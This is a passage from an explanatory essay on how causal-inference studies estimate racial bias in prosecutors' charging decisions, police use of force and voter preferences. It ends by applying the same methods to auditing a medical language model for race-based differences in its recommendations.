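They then applied the method to felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019, covering 14,686 arrests of Black people and 11,232 of white people. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjusting for criminal history, the alleged offence, the time and place, the use of a weapon and other details, they found that the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower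 to 0.2 points higher. Using the same method, they found that the rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women.

The data left out some of what prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence. According to the sensitivity analysis, an omitted factor that explained as much as criminal history would change the race estimate by less than 0.8 points. One that explained as much as the alleged offence or the district could change it considerably more. In the most extreme case, where the omitted factor explained as much as everything on record except the offence, the true effect could exceed 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race had a limited effect on charging in this county.

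That is a reasonable reading, but the likely direction of the error matters. For example, suppose police come across 100 Black and 100 white people, and the evidence of a crime is strong against 40 in each group. They arrest everyone against whom the evidence is strong, and many more Black than white people on weak evidence. The prosecutor charges 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, regardless of race.

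| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the police come across | 100 | 100 |
| Arrests on strong evidence | 40 | 40 |
| Arrests on weak evidence | 40 | 10 |
| Charges in strong cases | 32 | 32 |
| Charges in weak cases | 8 | 2 |
| Share of arrested people who face charges | 50% | 68% |
| Share of all 100 who face charges | 40% | 34% |

A fair prosecutor here charges arrested Black people 18 percentage points less often. If the two charging rates had been equal, as they nearly were in the county, she would have been treating Black people more harshly. So if the county's police also arrested Black people on weaker evidence, and the data didn't fully capture the strength of that evidence, an estimate near zero could hide bias.

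### Records that begin with a biased stop

The last two rows of the table also show how a fair prosecutor can pass on unfairness from the police. The prosecutor charges 40 Black people. If the police had treated Black people as they treat white people, they would have made 30 fewer arrests on weak evidence, and the prosecutor would have brought six fewer charges. Race as the prosecutor perceives it has no effect on charging, but race is still the reason for 15% of the charges against Black people.

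*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies this wider effect, with police force as the outcome instead of charges. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious offences such as assault, but stop Black people for jaywalking as well. Assaults are more likely to lead to force, so the records may show force in a larger share of white people's stops. An analyst who compares stops could then report a bias against white people. Control variables do not solve the problem for the wider effect, because some of the Black people in the records would not have been stopped if they had been white, and so would have faced no force.

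Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million stops by New York City police between 2003 and 2013. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. A comparison of recorded stops would attribute about 10% of these cases to race, while Knox and colleagues estimated 39%.

Most of the difference comes from one number, the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened if they had been white. An earlier study of New York implies that this share is about 32%. A rough calculation reproduces the result. If race accounts for 10% of the force in otherwise similar stops, white people in those stops would have faced force 90% as often. The other 68% of stops would remain, with 90% as much force in each, so about 61% of the force would have happened anyway and 39% would not.

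Knox and colleagues consider 32% a cautious estimate because the earlier study measured criminality by past arrests, which may themselves reflect bias. They get a similar number from the share of stops that turned up evidence of the suspected crime, 3.8% for white people and 2.5% for Black people. If the extra stops of Black people never turned up evidence, they would have to make up 34% of all stops of Black people to account for the lower rate. If some did, the share would be higher. But 34% is a minimum only if the other stops were equally likely to turn up evidence in both groups.

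The correction also requires that officers report all force, that they never stop a white person where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass, and that race is as good as random once the analyst adjusts for the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is strong. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report that one table of results for Black civilians mistakenly used 35% instead of 32%, an error that changes the figures slightly but not the conclusions.

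### Where the two sides disagree

A second paper, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020), directly challenges subset ignorability. They argue that in police data it holds only on a "knife-edge", when different biases happen to cancel exactly. If officers stop white people only for assault and Black people for assault or jaywalking, the condition requires them to use force equally often in both kinds of stop, and there is no reason to expect that they would.

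The argument is persuasive for force, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. His suspicion or mood can affect both decisions, and the records don't contain it. But Knox and colleagues also list situations in which the condition holds without any cancelling, including one where no hidden factor affects both decisions. Charging fits that situation if the prosecutor knows only what is in the file and the analyst has the same file.

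They were replying to an early draft by Gaebler and colleagues, which treated cases with one decision-maker and cases with two as formally alike. In the later version, Gaebler and colleagues agree that officers' use of force is a hard case, because it is difficult to imagine changing an officer's perception of race halfway through an encounter. The two sides therefore disagree less about prosecutors than their papers' titles suggest. The remaining question is whether the analyst has the whole file. A prosecutor who watches body camera footage, for example, may see the same demeanour that led the officer to make the arrest.

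Gaebler and colleagues ask whether prosecutors would treat people already arrested differently if their files stated another race. Knox and colleagues instead ask how an encounter would have gone, from the moment an officer saw the person, if that person had been of another race. Neither question covers the decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods, because both hold the location fixed.

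Gaebler and colleagues argue that a system can be unfair even if prosecutors handle cases equally. Their data include 1,637 arrests for drug possession, in which prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly the same rate. Black people nevertheless made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's population. They argue that this disparate impact is unjustified if prosecuting these cases does little for the community.

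### A white man arrested in Brownsville

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, object to the very idea of an imagined experiment that changes race alone, so better data would not satisfy them. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) illustrates their argument with a prosecutor who reads the file of a Black man with a long criminal record, arrested in Brownsville, a poor, largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. If only the stated race changes, the file describes a white man with a long record in a place where few white people live, and the prosecutor may wonder what he was doing there. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's terms, the Black man is "expected" and the white man "unexpected", so the experiment compares a typical member of one group with an unusual member of the other.

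The deeper objection rests on what philosophers call a constructivist view of race. On this view, being Black in America partly consists in living in certain places, attracting more attention from the police and being treated in certain ways by others. These facts also give the word "Black" its meaning for a prosecutor. Holding them all fixed removes much of what distinguishes being Black from being white, so the comparison is no longer between the two. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment in the counterfactual causal model".

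If this is right, measuring discrimination also requires a moral judgement about which differences between Black and white people's files are fair reasons for treating them differently. Researchers who study health gaps make a similar judgement when they choose which variables are allowable.

Someone who defends the narrow question can accept all of this. The law forbids prosecutors to charge people because of their race, and a man charged because of one word in his file has a complaint, even if a white man in his position would be unusual. But anyone who defends the question must also accept that an estimate near zero shows only that the word makes little difference when the rest of the file stays the same. Race could still make a substantial difference to who faces charges.

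Another response is to break race into parts. Leavitt describes a proposal by the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who compare race to a bundle of sticks, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and recommend studying one at a time. Knox and colleagues take a middle course, treating skin tone, dialect and clothing together as race but holding the place, the time and any criminal activity fixed. Researchers can also avoid the dispute by asking what would happen if a mediator such as insurance changed, as in the study of health spending.

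### From all-else-equal to within-race effects

Leavitt thinks both the critics and the defenders wrongly assume that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. In his account, an effect of race is a difference in how the same decision-makers would respond to two files, one about a Black person and one about a white person. The files may also differ in other ways. Let r(g, v) be the charging rate if every prosecutor read a file with stated race g and other contents v. At one extreme is the all-else-equal effect:

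Σ_v [r(Black, v) − r(white, v)] × P(v)

Both races have the same mix of other contents, P(v). At the other extreme is the within-race effect:

Σ_v r(Black, v) × P(v | Black) − Σ_v r(white, v) × P(v | white)

The within-race effect uses each race's own mix of files, so Black people's files come from Brownsville more often. It resembles the raw gap in charging rates, but the raw gap also depends on which prosecutors read which files. If Black people's files mostly went to stricter prosecutors, the difference in strictness would be part of the raw gap but not of the within-race effect.

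Mixed effects fall between the extremes, holding some contents equal and letting others vary. Suppose that for the same offence and evidence, prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of people arrested on the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part of Manhattan. The all-else-equal effect is zero if they pay no attention to race. But if 80% of Black arrests and 20% of white arrests are in Brownsville, prosecutors charge 56% of the Black people arrested and 44% of the white people arrested. The mixed effect that fixes offence and evidence but lets neighbourhood vary is therefore 12 points.

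Leavitt compares this with the definition of a disparity in *Unequal Treatment*, which excludes differences due to clinical need. Similarly, the bail study compared defendants who would behave equally well if released, without requiring their files to match.

One randomised experiment can estimate all of these effects. Each prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving any given kind of file, because otherwise differences between prosecutors would distort the result. The mix of neighbourhoods and criminal records can differ between Black and white people's files. Researchers usually make it the same and describe this as removing confounding. Leavitt argues that matching the mix only selects the all-else-equal effect, since the analyst can reweight the results to any mix, as long as every relevant kind of file appears in the experiment.

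### One experiment with two answers

Leavitt applies this to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues on whether Hispanic Americans prefer Hispanic politicians. Hispanic adults listened to a campaign speech by an invented candidate, Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. The listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

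Leavitt's main comparison uses only the speeches with some Spanish. The last row of the table describes real candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | White candidate | Hispanic candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating with an American accent | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average rating with a native accent | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Share of real candidates with a native accent | 4% | 83% |

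When both candidates have the same mix of accents, the effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), so this analysis finds no preference among Hispanic voters for candidates from their own group. When each candidate has the accents typical of his own group, the Hispanic candidate's average is about 0.60 and the white candidate's about 0.50. The within-race effect is therefore 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15), and this second analysis does find a preference.

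Both calculations are correct, but readers could dispute calling the second one "coethnic preference", because listeners rewarded a native accent equally whoever had it. Readers who regard the accent as part of being Hispanic will see a preference for Hispanic candidates, while those who regard it as a skill will see a preference for good Spanish.

The contrast also depends on leaving out the speeches in English. When both candidates spoke only English, listeners preferred the Hispanic one, so holding language equal does not always remove the preference.

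The experiment also shows that stating a person's race does not determine how others perceive it. When the white candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners took him for Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. To estimate the effect of perceived race, Leavitt divides the effect of the name and description on ratings by their effect on the share of listeners who perceived the candidate as Hispanic. For the English speeches, the estimate is 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). The calculation assumes that the name and description did not affect the ratings given by listeners whose perception of his race stayed the same.

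Leavitt answers the claim that causal inference has no room for race as constructivists understand it, but he does not settle which effect counts as discrimination. In the Brownsville example, prosecutors who never look at race still produce a 12-point gap, and whether they discriminate depends on whether they have a good reason to treat the two neighbourhoods differently. Leavitt accepts that choosing which effect counts as discrimination is often a moral decision. He argues that this choice determines what a study should estimate, and that the accuracy of the estimate is a separate matter.

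### Changing the stated race of a patient

If a hospital wants to use a language model, a program that generates text, for medical advice, an auditor can run the prosecutor experiment on it. She gives the model the same written case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, and compares its recommendations. The model can start afresh with each copy, which a person can't do. As Leavitt points out, a prosecutor who reads a second file later may be more tired or have a fuller docket, so her response doesn't show how she would have responded had she read that file first. The model's answers may vary by chance, but the auditor can repeat each version and compare the averages.

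She estimates the effect of the label with all else equal. If she uses names instead of stated races, her estimate may include the effects of other things the names suggest. In separate ratings that Leavitt cites, Americans associated "Josué" with being foreign and working-class as well as Hispanic. Stating the patient's income and insurance in every copy would leave less for the model to infer from the name.

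A difference between the copies is not always harmful. The bowel cancer algorithm that weighted family history differently by race would fail a test that changed only the stated race, even though it fitted the data better than the algorithm without race.

A model can also pass the test and still recommend less care for one group because of what that group's records contain. Suppose that patients in groups A and B are equally ill, but 90% of A's records and only 60% of B's include an earlier diagnosis, because B's members have seen fewer doctors. The model recommends a scan for 80% of patients with an earlier diagnosis and 50% of those without one, whatever their group, so changing only the group label makes no difference. Overall, however, it recommends a scan for 77% of A and 68% of B. To find this gap, the auditor would have to let the records vary with the group, as in Leavitt's within-race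 effect.

Neither test covers people who never become patients. Like the clinicians in the example of the two groups in pain, a language model might recommend treatment for every severe case it saw. Its answers would stay the same when the label changed, but the severely ill members of B who could not get to a clinic would still go untreated.
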